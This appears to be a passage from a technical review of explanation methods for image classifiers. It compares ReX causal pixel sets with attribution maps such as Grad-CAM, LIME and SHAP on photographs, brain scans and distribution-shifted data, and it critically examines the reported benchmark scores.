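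But Chockler and colleagues go too far when they claim that a low deletion score reflects the model and the type of image, not the quality of the explanation. All nine tools explained the same photographs on the same network, and their deletion scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.41. The number of sufficient sets in a photograph was the same for every tool, so it can't by itself account for the differences between them. A better test would compare the tools only on photographs with one sufficient set, like the bison, but the paper reports no such comparison.

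KernelSHAP's results give a better reason to distrust deletion. On ResNet50, it had a better deletion score than ReX, Grad-CAM, LIME or RISE, even though its pixel rankings were probably close to random. A map that ranks pixels at random should have equal insertion and deletion scores, because showing a random 30% of the pixels is the same as hiding a random 70%. KernelSHAP's insertion and deletion scores on ImageNet were 0.25 and 0.26 for ResNet50, 0.35 and 0.35 for the transformer, and 0.40 and 0.41 for ConvNeXt. Default settings may have caused the near-random rankings, since estimating a Shapley value for each of tens of thousands of pixels takes a great many runs.

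Deleting pixels in a random order scatters holes over the whole photograph, and Hooker and colleagues' experiments showed how badly ResNet-50 performs on such images. ReX, Grad-CAM and LIME mark compact regions, so they leave most of the picture intact for longer. Scattered maps therefore have an advantage in deletion scores. This advantage can't fully explain GradientSHAP's score of 0.10, which is far better than the 0.26 of a nearly random order. GradientSHAP does seem to find pixels whose removal matters.

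The same reasoning makes some of ReX's wins less convincing. If scattered holes ruin a photograph, then scattered visible pixels on a blank background are also hard to recognise, and methods that rank single pixels will do badly on insertion and size even if they find the pixels that matter. Smoothing alone cut the average pixel set for Integrated Gradients from 40.6% of the image to 18.5%. The fairest comparison for ReX is with other tools that mark compact regions, mainly Grad-CAM and LIME. On ResNet50, ReX scored modestly better than both on insertion and between them on deletion.

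### Do size and insertion favour ReX?

The size of the pixel set is close to what ReX is designed to minimise, and no other tool in the comparison searches for a small sufficient set. Integrated Gradients divides the class score among the pixels, and even a correct division may not rank the pixels of a sufficient set highest.

Chockler and colleagues defend set size as a measure because a larger set contains more irrelevant pixels. Size is a reasonable measure for finding which pixels are enough for the class, but less so for finding which pixels influenced the score. In Kelly and Chockler's study, most of ReX's lead disappeared when the sets also had to restore the original confidence. Insertion scores take confidence into account, but a ranking by responsibility still has an advantage because it puts pixels from small sufficient sets first.

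How much of a causal method's success comes from causal reasoning, and how much from aiming at the quantity being measured? A comparison with a different method helps to separate the two. Tan (2025), in *Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers*, trained a neural network to select a few patches of each image. If $X_S$ is the selected part, $X_{\bar S}$ the rest and $Y$ the classifier's output, the training maximises

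$$I(X_S; Y \mid X_{\bar S}),$$

the information that the selected patches add about the output once the rest is known. The test showed the classifier only the selected patches and counted how often its prediction stayed the same.

Two of the rival methods, L2X and INVASE, also train a network to select patches that preserve the prediction, but neither has a causal objective. For telling handwritten 3s from 8s with four patches of 4 by 4 pixels, the results were:

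| Method | Predictions preserved |
|---|---|
| Tan's causal selector | 95.1% |
| INVASE | 94.5% |
| L2X | 94.0% |
| Plain gradient | 86.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 80.2% |

The causal selector beat Grad-CAM by 14.9 percentage points and INVASE beat Grad-CAM by 14.3, so nearly all of the causal selector's advantage came from training a selector for this kind of task. The gap between the two selectors was wider on small colour photographs. With 20% of the pixels visible, for example, the causal selector preserved 60.8% of bird-versus-truck predictions, compared with 58.2% for INVASE and 57.6% for Grad-CAM. These figures aren't far above what guessing would give with only two classes.

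There is also reason to doubt that the selector is causal. Tan starts from a measure of causal influence that uses interventions, and proves that it equals the formula above. The proof assumes that we learn as much about the selected patches by setting the rest of the image to some value as by observing that value. For pixels this is false whenever the two parts are correlated, because overwriting one part of an image file doesn't change the other.

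### Photographs with a black patch

The Photobombing images come closer to having a known right answer. Chockler and colleagues placed a black patch on each image where it did not change the classifier's prediction. They argue that a good explanation should therefore include as little of the patch as possible. On ResNet50, 97% of the average ReX set lay outside the patch, compared with 89% for LIME and 85% for Grad-CAM.

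KernelSHAP's nearly random sets covered 66% of the image and lay 92% outside the patch, which suggests that the patch covers about 8% of a typical image. About 8% of a random set of pixels would therefore fall inside the patch by chance. Only 3% of ReX's set was inside, much less than chance. Grad-CAM had 15% inside, nearly twice as much as chance. Grad-CAM's coarse grid may be part of the reason, since a cell that covers the edge of an object can easily cover some of the patch as well.

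This is one of ReX's more convincing results, because its search does not use the position of the patch. However, if ReX also hides pixels by making them black, a patch pixel looks the same whether it is visible or hidden, so no masking experiment could show that it matters. Repeating the test with patches of several colours would settle this.

The Photobombing images are a weak test of distribution shift. Chockler and colleagues made sure the patches didn't change the prediction, so the test excludes shifts that cause misclassification. The patches also don't alter which backgrounds objects usually appear against, and the rest of each photograph keeps its original lighting, camera and scenery. The change was mild for the tools too, as ReX's average set covered 3.0% of the image and Grad-CAM's 4.6%, both close to the figures for ordinary ImageNet photographs. Even though the predicted class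 stayed the same, the patches may have lowered the classifier's confidence.

### Brain scans

Blake, Chockler and colleagues (2023), in *MRxaI*, extended the comparison to medical images. They tested ReX, Grad-CAM, LIME, SHAP and RISE on a network that detects tumours in slices of brain scans. The scans came from 110 patients at five institutions in the United States, and a radiologist had outlined the tumours. The tests used the 1,252 slices in which the network had correctly detected a tumour. The study comes from the group that developed ReX, so it is not independent evidence for the method.

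To compare each tool's pixel set $X$ with the radiologist's outline $Y$, they used the Dice coefficient,

$$\frac{2\,|X \cap Y|}{|X| + |Y|},$$

which is 1 if the two coincide and 0 if they don't overlap. ReX averaged 0.42, Grad-CAM 0.33, SHAP 0.27, LIME 0.16 and RISE 0.10. The scores for ReX and Grad-CAM varied a lot between slices, with standard deviations of about 0.2.

Unlike set size, this measure does not favour small explanations. A set that covers a quarter of the tumour and nothing else scores only $2 \times 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.4$, even if that quarter is all the network needs. ReX's lead here is therefore harder to explain by the choice of measure.

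A second measure, which Blake and colleagues devised themselves, combines the Dice coefficient with the relative size of the set and its distance from the tumour. If a set has several separate areas, the measure averages their scores. ReX scored 0.55 and Grad-CAM 0.41. Grad-CAM's sets had nine separate areas on average, and ReX's had between one and two. Blake and colleagues concede that Grad-CAM's areas often lie within a single region, so they would distract a clinician less than nine scattered areas would.

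LIME did poorly because it depends on its initial patches, which Chockler and colleagues describe as medically meaningless in these brain scans. ReX avoids this problem by cutting the image at random. SHAP did better than LIME here, although KernelSHAP did poorly on photographs. Blake and colleagues gave SHAP 2,000 masked images per slice and let it mask groups of pixels, which supports the suspicion that KernelSHAP's settings caused its poor results on photographs.

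The outline shows where the tumour is, but the network may have used something else. Grad-CAM often marked areas near the skull, which lowered its score. Blake and colleagues suggest that the sharp edges there confuse the network because tumours also have sharp edges. If so, Grad-CAM was right to mark them, and it scored lower for correctly showing what the network used. A user checking for shortcuts would want to see the skull in the explanation. The outlines in VOC and ECSSD cause the same problem, since a tool that correctly reveals a reliance on grass gets a lower score.

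### From convolutional networks to transformers

Most comparisons of attribution methods have used convolutional networks, and a method that wins there may do badly on other architectures. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 attribution methods on ResNet-50 and seven networks that use attention in different ways, using the same 1,000 ImageNet photographs throughout. The benchmark did not include ReX, but it is independent of the ReX group and shows how far results from one network hold on another.

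One test checked whether the highest-scoring pixel lay inside a box around the object. The researchers ranked the methods on each network and computed the correlation between the rankings for every pair of networks. The correlation averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. It was 0.17 between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, which uses a form of attention that needs less computation. Grad-CAM's highest-scoring pixel was in the box 98% of the time on ResNet-50 and 55% of the time on EfficientViT-B2, below the 61% for randomly chosen pixels.

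The box test is easy to pass by chance. Many objects are large and central, so a map can pass by marking the middle of the picture. Nishankar and colleagues therefore also measured the share of each map's total score that fell within the object's exact outline, for six gradient and Grad-CAM methods. Outlines covered 18% of the image on average. No method put more than 60% of its score inside them on any network, including networks on which Grad-CAM had passed the box test every time. VarGrad, which measures how much the gradient varies when noise is added to the image, equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

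These results cast doubt on ReX's win over Grad-CAM on the transformer. Chockler and colleagues found that Grad-CAM needed 63% of an ImageNet photograph to restore the class, more than KernelSHAP, whose rankings were nearly random. Grad-CAM also overlapped the outlined objects no better than KernelSHAP did. But in the benchmark by Nishankar and colleagues, Grad-CAM put 56% of its score inside the outlines on a closely related transformer, more than any of the other five methods. The choice of layer for Grad-CAM's feature maps may explain the conflict. Nishankar and colleagues point out that the last grid of patches in such a transformer receives no gradient, so they used an earlier point in the last block. ReX may therefore have beaten a badly configured Grad-CAM. LIME is the more meaningful comparison on this network, and ReX beat it on size but not on insertion.

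The benchmark also tried to measure faithfulness directly. One measure hides random groups of 224 pixels and checks whether the output falls most when the hidden pixels have high attribution scores. All 13 methods scored close to zero on all eight networks, and the differences between methods were not statistically significant ($p = 0.57$). The methods may still differ in faithfulness, because each group was less than half a percent of the image and hiding it probably changed the output too little to show a difference. Another faithfulness measure gave larger differences between methods, but they were not quite significant after a correction for multiple tests. Grad-CAM's score on this measure was also positive on some networks and negative on others.

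Occlusion is the method in this benchmark closest to a causal explanation. It slides a grey square over the photograph and records the drop in the class score. It took 11 seconds per image, compared with 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM, and found the object less often on six of the eight networks. On the two versions of EfficientViT, however, it scored 96% and 88% in the box test, compared with 70% and 55% for Grad-CAM. One likely reason is that Occlusion makes no assumption about how positions inside the network correspond to places in the photograph. ReX makes no such assumption either, which may help explain why it had the smallest sets on all three networks in its own comparison.

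None of these four studies tests whether causal explanations hold up better than attribution maps on photographs from a new place or camera, or whether people make better decisions with one kind of explanation than with the other. Both studies that include ReX come from its developers. Nishankar and colleagues name FunnyBirds, a collection of computer-generated birds, as a next step towards tests with a known causal answer. The evidence so far supports the narrower claim that ReX finds smaller sufficient pixel sets than the attribution methods it has been compared with.

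## What happens to explanations when test images come from elsewhere?

If a classifier recognises a cow by its head, a faithful attribution map should mark the head in both a meadow image and a beach image, wherever the head appears. Another classifier might rely on grass in the meadow image and use the head only in the beach image, where there is no grass. Its map should change from grass to head. A map that marked the head in both images would be stable but wrong about the meadow image.

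So a measurement of how much explanations change after a distribution shift tells us little unless we also know whether the model's evidence changed.

Even a correct map can look unstable. Researchers often compare two maps by *intersection over union* (IoU), the number of pixels marked in both maps divided by the number marked in at least one. If two random maps each mark a share $p$ of the pixels, their expected overlap is about

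$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2-p}.$$

Two random maps that each mark 10% of the pixels have an overlap, measured as intersection over union, of about 0.05. If each marks 80%, the overlap rises to about 0.67. Perfect maps of the same object can score lower than random ones. If the object moves sideways by its own width, the maps from before and after the move share no pixels, so their overlap is 0.

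If we know exactly how the picture changed, we can apply the same change to the old map before comparing it with the new one. For a horizontal flip $t$, the map $A(x)$ should satisfy $A(t(x)) = t(A(x))$, a property called *equivariance*. But we have no such $t$ for pictures from a new farm, because they show other cows in other places, and no pixel in a new picture corresponds to a particular pixel in an old one.

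### Blurring the same photograph

Blurring a photograph leaves every object in place, so the maps before and after can be compared position by position. In *Debiased-CAM to mitigate image perturbations with faithful visual explanations of machine learning*, Zhang, Dimiccoli and Lim (2022) compared Grad-CAM maps this way. They blurred photographs, tinted them orange or blue, or blended daytime scenes with night-time ones, then correlated each new map with the map of the unaltered image. The correlation generally fell as the change grew stronger. In one example, the map for "fish" on a blurred photograph highlighted a man instead of the fish.

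They count a map as faithful if it matches the clean picture's map. But they also write that a blurred picture's map shows which parts of it matter to the network's output. If that is right, the map marking the man was the faithful one, and the network relied on different evidence when the picture was blurred. A blurry fish may be hard to recognise, and a man in the picture may be a useful clue if people often pose with their catch.

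To fix this, they trained a new network to label the blurred pictures correctly and to produce Grad-CAM maps that matched the original network's maps for the clean versions. On blurred pictures from wearable cameras, ordinary fine-tuning raised the agreement with the clean maps by less than 44%, and the new training raised it by up to 229%. The new network also classified blurred pictures better than the fine-tuned one.

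Zhang and his co-authors then asked 32 people to rate maps of blurred pictures on a scale of 1 to 10. The ordinary network's maps averaged 3.05 to 4.98, depending on the blur, and the new network's maps averaged 6.00 to 7.21. People preferred maps that marked the labelled object, but their ratings don't measure whether those maps were faithful.

### Grad-CAM at new camera locations

Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, studied natural shifts, where no clean copy of the test picture exists. They used about 11,000 of the camera-trap pictures that Beery and her co-authors collected, from four locations, and VLCS, which combines four photograph collections with about 25,000 images. For each dataset, they trained a ResNet-50 on three of the four sources and tested it on the fourth, leaving out each source in turn.

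They scored the Grad-CAM maps with the insertion test, starting from a blurred copy of the image. On the camera-trap pictures, they compared ordinary training with two methods designed for distribution shift. GroupDRO concentrates on the group of training pictures with the worst results, and IRM looks for features that predict the label the same way in every group.

| Training | Insertion score, familiar locations | Insertion score, new location |
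|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.778 | 0.584 |
| GroupDRO | 0.742 | 0.597 |
| IRM | 0.612 | 0.520 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the explanations are not robust, and that the two special methods do even worse than ordinary training. The second claim fits the results on VLCS, where ordinary training scored 0.819 and the special methods scored 0.766 and 0.760. It doesn't fit the camera-trap results, where GroupDRO scored slightly higher than ordinary training at the new location and both special methods' scores fell less.

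The first claim is harder to judge because an insertion score depends on the classifier as well as the map. After ordinary training, the classifier correctly classified only 46.1% of the pictures from a new location. Li and colleagues rescaled the scores so that the full picture always scored 1, which corrects for the general loss of confidence. But if a classifier picks up little evidence for the right animal, it may reach its final score only when nearly the whole picture is visible, regardless of how the map orders the pixels.

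They also show maps that mark tree branches along with the animal, even when the prediction is correct, and call these explanations unreliable because the most useful features should be the same everywhere. It is reasonable to expect this of a classifier, but not of its explanations.

### Training for explanations that agree across locations

The remedy Li and colleagues propose, Distributionally Robust Explanations (DRE), changes the classifier. During training it does the following:

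1. Take two pictures with the same label from different sources, such as coyotes at two camera locations.
2. Compute a Grad-CAM map for each.
3. Blend the two pictures, and blend their maps in the same proportion.
4. Compute the map of the blended picture, and penalise any difference from the blended map.
5. Penalise large map values as well, since a classifier could otherwise satisfy step 4 with maps that mark everything equally.

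With $\ell$ for the ordinary training loss, $g$ for the map and $D$ for a measure of distance, the quantity to minimise is

$$\ell + \lambda\, D\big[g(\tau x + (1-\tau)x'),\; \tau g(x) + (1-\tau)g(x')\big] + \gamma\big(\|g(x)\|_1 + \|g(x')\|_1\big).$$

This design is appealing because nobody has to outline the animals or find matching pictures. Most of the blends are mild, since about two thirds are at least 90% one picture under the distribution that Li and colleagues use for $\tau$.

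The table compares DRE with ordinary training and with CGC, an earlier method that also trains for consistent maps. Inconsistency is the step 4 distance, measured on new images and scaled so that ordinary training averages 1.

| Test images | Training | Inconsistency | Insertion | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera traps | Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.584 | 46.1% |
| Camera traps | CGC | 0.387 | 0.298 | 47.8% |
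| Camera traps | DRE | 0.221 | 0.644 | 53.0% |
| VLCS | Ordinary | 1.000 | 0.819 | 77.5% |
| VLCS | CGC | 0.956 | 0.632 | 76.1% |
| VLCS | DRE | 0.286 | 0.840 | 79.5% |

DRE improved accuracy as well as consistency. About half of the gain on camera traps came from one location, where accuracy rose from 49.8% to 64.1%. At another location, the gain was 0.2 points. The accuracies for ordinary training came from an earlier benchmark instead of new runs, so small differences are hard to trust.

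Consistency can be a poor guide to the quality of an explanation. On camera-trap pictures, CGC produced far more consistent maps than ordinary training did, but their insertion score was only half as high.

A further experiment separates consistency from accuracy more sharply. With one of the VLCS collections as the test set, Li and colleagues removed the consistency penalty and kept only the penalty on large map values. Inconsistency fell to 0.364, much lower than the 0.773 of the full method. Accuracy, however, was 71.2%, compared with 74.6% for ordinary training and 80.2% for the full method. A likely reason is that the remaining penalty shrinks all the values in the maps, and small numbers are close together whatever the maps mark. (The main results list the full method's inconsistency on the same collection as 0.229, not 0.773. Differences in scaling are too small to explain that, so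 the accuracy figures deserve more weight than the consistency figures.)

### Selecting regions in unfamiliar pictures

Unlike Grad-CAM, *subset selection* hides parts of the image from the classifier, which makes it more similar to the causal pixel sets. It divides the image into regions and adds them one at a time, choosing whichever most improves a combined score. The score is higher when the chosen regions support the prediction, leave little evidence behind when removed, and are not redundant. The method then ranks the regions by the order in which it added them.

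Gupta, Prasad and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Subset Selection for Robust Visual Explainability under Distribution Shifts*, tested it on a classifier trained on CUB, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They used three kinds of shifted pictures: NABirds, another bird collection with 555 species; 50 classes of non-animals from CIFAR-100, a collection of small images; and CUB photographs with added noise and geometric distortions. The comparison included HSIC-Attribution, a method for attribution maps that measures the statistical dependence between parts of the picture and the output. These are the insertion scores:

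| Method | CUB | NABirds | Non-animals | Distorted CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC map, grid | 0.684 | 0.372 | 0.105 | 0.142 |
| Subset selection, grid | 0.683 | 0.410 | 0.130 | 0.161 |
| Subset selection, superpixels | 0.725 | 0.523 | 0.311 | 0.368 |
| The same with the repair | 0.737 | 0.556 | 0.349 | 0.380 |

On familiar birds, the map and subset selection tie when they use the same grid. On all three shifted sets, subset selection scores slightly higher, which is a small point in favour of methods that experiment on the classifier. Using *superpixels* (patches that follow the outlines in the picture) raises the score far more than switching from the map to subset selection does.

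Gupta and colleagues read the drop from left to right as a failure of the explanations, but the deletion scores suggest that the classifier may have become less confident. For subset selection with superpixels, the deletion score improved, falling from 0.027 on CUB to 0.017 on NABirds. It should have risen if the method had simply become worse at finding the important regions. Lower confidence would explain both changes, because halving every probability halves both scores. Dividing the scores by the classifier's confidence in the full image, as Chockler and colleagues did in their tests of ReX, would help separate the two causes.

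As with the yak, an explanation for a non-animal picture can only account for why the classifier gave it the wrong label, such as the name of a bird for a sweet pepper.

The repair replaces one part of the combined score with an estimate of how uncertain the network is about the visible regions:

1. Add random noise to the network's weights, in proportion to how much the weights of each layer vary, and add more of it if the picture is unlike the training pictures.
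2. Run the network and record how sensitive its output is to the activations of each layer.
3. Repeat several times and average.
4. Measure how far these sensitivities are from the values typical of training pictures, taking their usual spread into account.
5. Give the regions a lower score the greater this distance is.

With superpixels, the repair raised insertion on every set but barely reduced the drop from CUB to the other sets. Subset selection kept 72% of its CUB score on NABirds before the repair and 75% after it. On distorted birds, it kept 51% before and 52% after. In a second experiment, on a model that locates objects in pictures, the repair raised insertion in all eight comparisons but made deletion worse in seven, with the score on one set rising from 0.028 to 0.105.

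The repair also favours regions on which the network behaves as it did in training, so it may leave out an unfamiliar region that determined the output.

None of these three studies includes ReX, counterfactual images or concept effects, so the slight advantage of subset selection is only indirect evidence about ReX. Anani and colleagues compared circuits across shifted collections, but not explanations of single images. A direct test would compute pixel sets and attribution maps for the same classifier on images from old and new camera locations, and experiment on the background to check whether the evidence the classifier uses had changed.

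### Whose stability is it?

Elangovan and Ting (2026), in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, argue that a study needs to test more than one attribution method before crediting one network with more stable explanations than another. They trained three convolutional networks to sort chest X-rays into five classes, and compared each network's attribution maps before and after fine-tuning. The X-rays stayed the same, so the comparison involves a change in the model, not a distribution shift. They used only the 2,430 test images that all three networks classified correctly at both stages.

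| Network | Overlap, LayerCAM | Overlap, Grad-CAM++ | Correlation, LayerCAM | Correlation, Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 | 0.220 | 0.386 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 | 0.368 | 0.345 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 | 0.403 | 0.506 |

LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are both related to Grad-CAM, yet the network with the highest overlap differs between them. Elangovan and Ting recommend DenseNet201 when explanations matter, because its overlap hardly depends on the attribution method.

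They also report correlations, which undermine that advice. For both methods, ranking the networks by correlation gives the exact reverse of ranking them by overlap. One possible reason is the size of the marked area. They counted a pixel as marked if it reached only 20% of the map's range, so a diffuse map could mark most of the X-ray. Two maps that each mark about 87% of an image at random would overlap by 0.777. Stability therefore depends on the measure as well as on the model and the method, and an overlap is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the marked areas.

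The kind of image also affects how well an explanation method scores. In *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, Grad-CAM had the best insertion score of 11 methods for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet (0.630) and the worst for a ResNet-50 trained on images of blood cells (0.099). This is a reason to retest an explanation method before using it on a new kind of image, although the comparison doesn't test distribution shift, because each network was given the kind of image it had trained on.

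### Training for the same evidence after a flip

Flips and rotations avoid the problem of the missing $t$, since we know where every part of the picture went. Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition*, use this to train classifiers. Their method first runs subset selection on a picture until the chosen regions alone give the class a score of 0.7. It then flips the picture and trains the network so that the corresponding regions rank highest, in the same order, and again reach 0.7. The extra training applies only to pictures that the network classifies correctly and confidently and whose chosen regions are small.

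For a vision transformer on 100 of the ImageNet classes, the stability of explanations under flipping rose from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell from 93.60% to 93.32%. For a larger transformer, stability rose from 0.15 to 0.23 and accuracy fell by 0.27 percentage points.

The rise in stability is less impressive than it looks, because smaller regions alone could account for much of it. Stability is measured as the overlap between the regions before and after the flip. If together they cover more than two thirds of the image, the overlap is multiplied by the share left uncovered. The regions covered 55% of the image on average before the extra training and between 24% and 37% afterwards, depending on which of the paper's tables is used. Random regions of those sizes would score about 0.08 before and 0.14 to 0.23 after. Jiao and colleagues also measured stability with the same search method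 they had used in training. When they used a gradient-based method to check whether the maps marked the labelled object, the results hardly changed for the first transformer.

Did more consistent evidence make the classifiers more accurate? On the full ImageNet collection, the transformer's accuracy rose from 81.44% to 82.58%, but ordinary fine-tuning also raised it, to 82.15%. The gains were larger on two difficult collections:

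| Training of the transformer | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 81.44% | 36.13% | 16.00% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 82.15% | 36.55% | 19.59% |
| CGC | 82.50% | 39.12% | 19.65% |
| DRE | 78.77% | 35.83% | 13.55% |
| Jiao and colleagues | 82.58% | 40.87% | 21.09% |

ObjectNet shows objects in unusual poses and settings. Results on convolutional networks were mixed. ResNet-50 improved by 0.03 to 0.85 points on cropped, rotated, warped and shrunken pictures, while ConvNeXt improved on two of these four types and got worse on the other two. Both networks lost a little accuracy on ordinary pictures.

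DRE did badly here, although it had done well on camera traps. It was designed for training images from several known sources, and ImageNet isn't divided by source, so the test may be unfair. The comparison with CGC is also slightly uneven, because Jiao and colleagues trained their own method with a learning rate a quarter as large, and smaller steps can preserve more of what the original network had learned. Their preprint is unfinished, and one passage still contains a reminder to verify the name of a measure.

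Their own variations on the training suggest that consistency is not what raises accuracy. Two versions had the same accuracy, 93.32%, even though their stability was 0.27 and 0.05. In another series, the strongest consistency training gave the highest stability, 0.34, but the lowest accuracy, 92.82%. Training for consistent explanations can still produce a better classifier, as it did on the camera traps.

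### Changed explanations as an alarm

If explanations change when the data change, perhaps that change can serve as a warning. A simple alarm would compare the explanations for this month's images with those for the training images and alert someone when they differ too much.

Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, offer a score that could be used this way. Their Explanation Reliability Index turns a measured change in explanations, $\Delta$, into $1/(1+\Delta)$, so that 1 means no change. Different versions cover small amounts of noise, redundant inputs, retrained models, passing time and distribution shift. For a shift from distribution $P$ to $P'$, the change is the distance between the average explanations $E(x)$:

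$$\Delta_D = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[E(x)],\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim P'}[E(x)]\big).$$

Their main experiments cover the other versions but not this one. They also point out that a high score does not make an explanation useful, since an explanation identical for every input scores a perfect 1. On small colour images, Integrated Gradients scored 0.99 under slight noise, although its maps mostly highlighted edges.

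Because the version for distribution shift averages explanations, it does not detect the change at the beach farm. As an invented example, suppose an explanation consists of two numbers, the contributions of the animal and of the grass. In training, half the pictures show cows on grass, with contributions of 3 and 2, and half show camels on sand, with 0 and 0. The averages are 1.5 and 1. On the new farm, half the pictures show cows on sand (3 and 0) and half show camels on grass (0 and 2). The averages are again 1.5 and 1, so $\Delta_D$ is zero and the score is a perfect 1, even though none of the explanations on the new farm occurred in training.

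A better alarm checks explanations one by one. For example, one can train a second classifier to tell old explanations from new ones and raise the alarm if it succeeds on explanations it wasn't trained on. In the farm example, it would succeed every time.

Such an alarm has some advantages over one that monitors the images or the predictions. If the farmer paints a fence that the cow classifier ignores, a detector that compares pixels may go off, but faithful explanations stay the same. If the contributions of animal and grass change from 3 and 2 to 2 and 3, the total is still 5, so a detector that monitors only the score misses the change.

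Those advantages depend on faithful explanations. Maps from Integrated Gradients still show the outline of a bird after much of the network has been randomized, so a change in such maps may only mean that the pictures changed. The alarm would also go off if the cows moved from the left of the picture to the right, unless it compared something that doesn't depend on position, such as how much of the map lies on the animal. The uncertainty estimate from Gupta and colleagues could also serve as an alarm, since they describe how it should react to each kind of shift, but their description gives no detection or false-alarm rates.

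Alarms of this type can't detect a change in the correct labels alone. If biologists decide that one species is really two, many of the classifier's predictions become wrong, even though the pictures, the classifier and its explanations stay the same.

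## Can an explanation show in advance that a classifier will fail after a shift?

An alarm that compares explanations can go off only after the new pictures arrive. A developer would rather know before deployment that a classifier depends on something the next farm won't have. Part of the reputation of attribution maps comes from a few cases in which they seemed to reveal such a dependence in advance.

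### The watermark study in full

Clark and colleagues designed their watermark experiment to test that reputation. Each of their three collections had 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, with the watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats (confounded), on half of each (balanced) or on none. They trained 25 convolutional networks on each collection and tested all of them on all three. The average AUROCs were:

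| Trained on | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The networks in the first row fail after a shift. They do worse when half the cats have a watermark than when no picture has one, presumably because a watermark on a cat leads to the wrong label, while the absence of watermarks only removes a useful cue.

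To test whether attribution maps can tell the first row from the other two, Clark and colleagues made a watermarked copy of each clean test picture and computed maps for both versions. They used Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, two variants of LRP, and Deconvolution, an older method that also works backwards through the network. They divided the average absolute score inside the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. The ratio was about 1 for clean pictures and about 2 for watermarked ones, whichever collection the network had trained on.

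Whether the test picture had a watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in this ratio, depending on the method. Whether the watermark had predicted the label in training explained only 2% to 3%.

The 2% to 3% comes from comparing only the confounded and balanced networks. With all three kinds included, the training collection explained 8% to 31%, so the maps did depend on what the networks had learned. That difference doesn't help find shortcuts, though, because the watermark scored highest in the networks that had never seen one. Those scores may be partly faithful, because the unfamiliar mark did affect these networks, lowering their AUROC from 0.90 to 0.87 when half the pictures had watermarks.

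A further experiment is evidence against the maps being faithful overall. Clark and colleagues reversed the colour encoding, so that 0 meant white and 1 meant black, and trained new networks, which did about as well as the originals. The watermark now lowered the ratio instead of raising it for GradientSHAP and one variant of LRP, and for Integrated Gradients on two of the three kinds of network. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives a low score to any pixel stored as a number near zero, which now includes the bright ones. Much of the original highlighting must therefore have come from the colour encoding.

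They also studied lightness, a shortcut that has no location in the image. They took 15,000 pictures of animals and 15,000 of vehicles, darkened half the animals and brightened half the vehicles. Networks trained on these pictures had an AUROC of 0.97, which fell to 0.64 when lightness was no longer correlated with class. For four of the five methods, the share of importance given to lightness mostly followed the test picture's brightness. The exception was deconvolution, whose maps responded to darkening and brightening only for networks that had learned the shortcut.

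The study was limited to one type of network and the methods' default settings, and it discarded the sign of every score. Signed maps might have separated confounded networks from balanced ones better, because a watermark should push a confounded network towards "dog" in nearly every picture and a balanced network in no consistent direction.

### Suppressors, and a paired test

Even a perfectly faithful map can mark a harmless watermark, because the watermark may be a suppressor. Suppose a classifier reads two numbers from a picture, the brightness $x_1$ of the animal's face and the brightness $x_2$ of a patch of sky. Dogs have $s = 1$ and cats have $s = -1$, and a watermark of random strength $w$ brightens both places:

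$$x_1 = s + w, \qquad x_2 = w .$$

The sky, $x_2$, has no relation to the label, but the best classifier uses it. That classifier, $f = x_1 - x_2 = s$, is always right, whereas one that uses only $x_1$ misclassifies a cat under a strong watermark as a dog. Since $f$ depends on $x_2$ as much as on $x_1$, a faithful map has to mark the sky. A causal explanation that changes one patch at a time has to mark it too, because raising $x_2$ alone lowers the output.

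Adding the whole watermark to a clean picture raises both numbers by $w$, so the output changes by $w - w = 0$. The output of a classifier that had learned the watermark as a sign of dogs, such as $f = x_1 + x_2$, would change by $2w$. A paired test therefore runs the classifier on the same pictures with and without the watermark. The average difference in output is the watermark's concept effect. If $f$ is the dog score, a large positive effect is a warning that watermarked cats will rank too high. The effect is best computed separately for cats and dogs, since opposite effects could cancel.

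Clark and colleagues had the image pairs needed for such a test but used them to compare attribution maps. They did not test a causal method, so their results are not direct evidence that one would have done better. Their AUROCs suggest that the paired test would have worked, because the balanced networks, unlike the confounded ones, ranked the pictures almost equally well wherever the watermarks were. However, someone would have to suspect the watermark before they could run the test.

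### What is left of the horse-photograph discovery?

The best argument for attribution maps is that they can suggest which features a classifier may be wrongly relying on. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues applied LRP to a classifier of horses and cars, and the maps highlighted a photographer's watermark that was much more common in one class than in the other. In another well-known case, LIME showed that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow behind them. Nobody had to name the watermark or the snow beforehand, which is an advantage over concept effects.

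The 2026 study undermines the inference from a watermark highlighted on a map to a faulty classifier, but it doesn't refute the horse discovery. The stronger clue in the horse case came from the photographs themselves, where the watermark was unevenly distributed between the classes. The map drew attention to the watermark, but an edge detector might have done the same.

The wolf example is less affected because it used LIME, which was not among the five methods and which hides patches of the image to see how the prediction changes. A map can still be a sensible place to start if a paired test follows.

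### Maps that match the doctor's outline

Doubts about using attribution maps this way predate the watermark study. In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) expected classifiers with better maps to cope better with distribution shift. They tested this by training networks to ignore everything outside a region marked as relevant.

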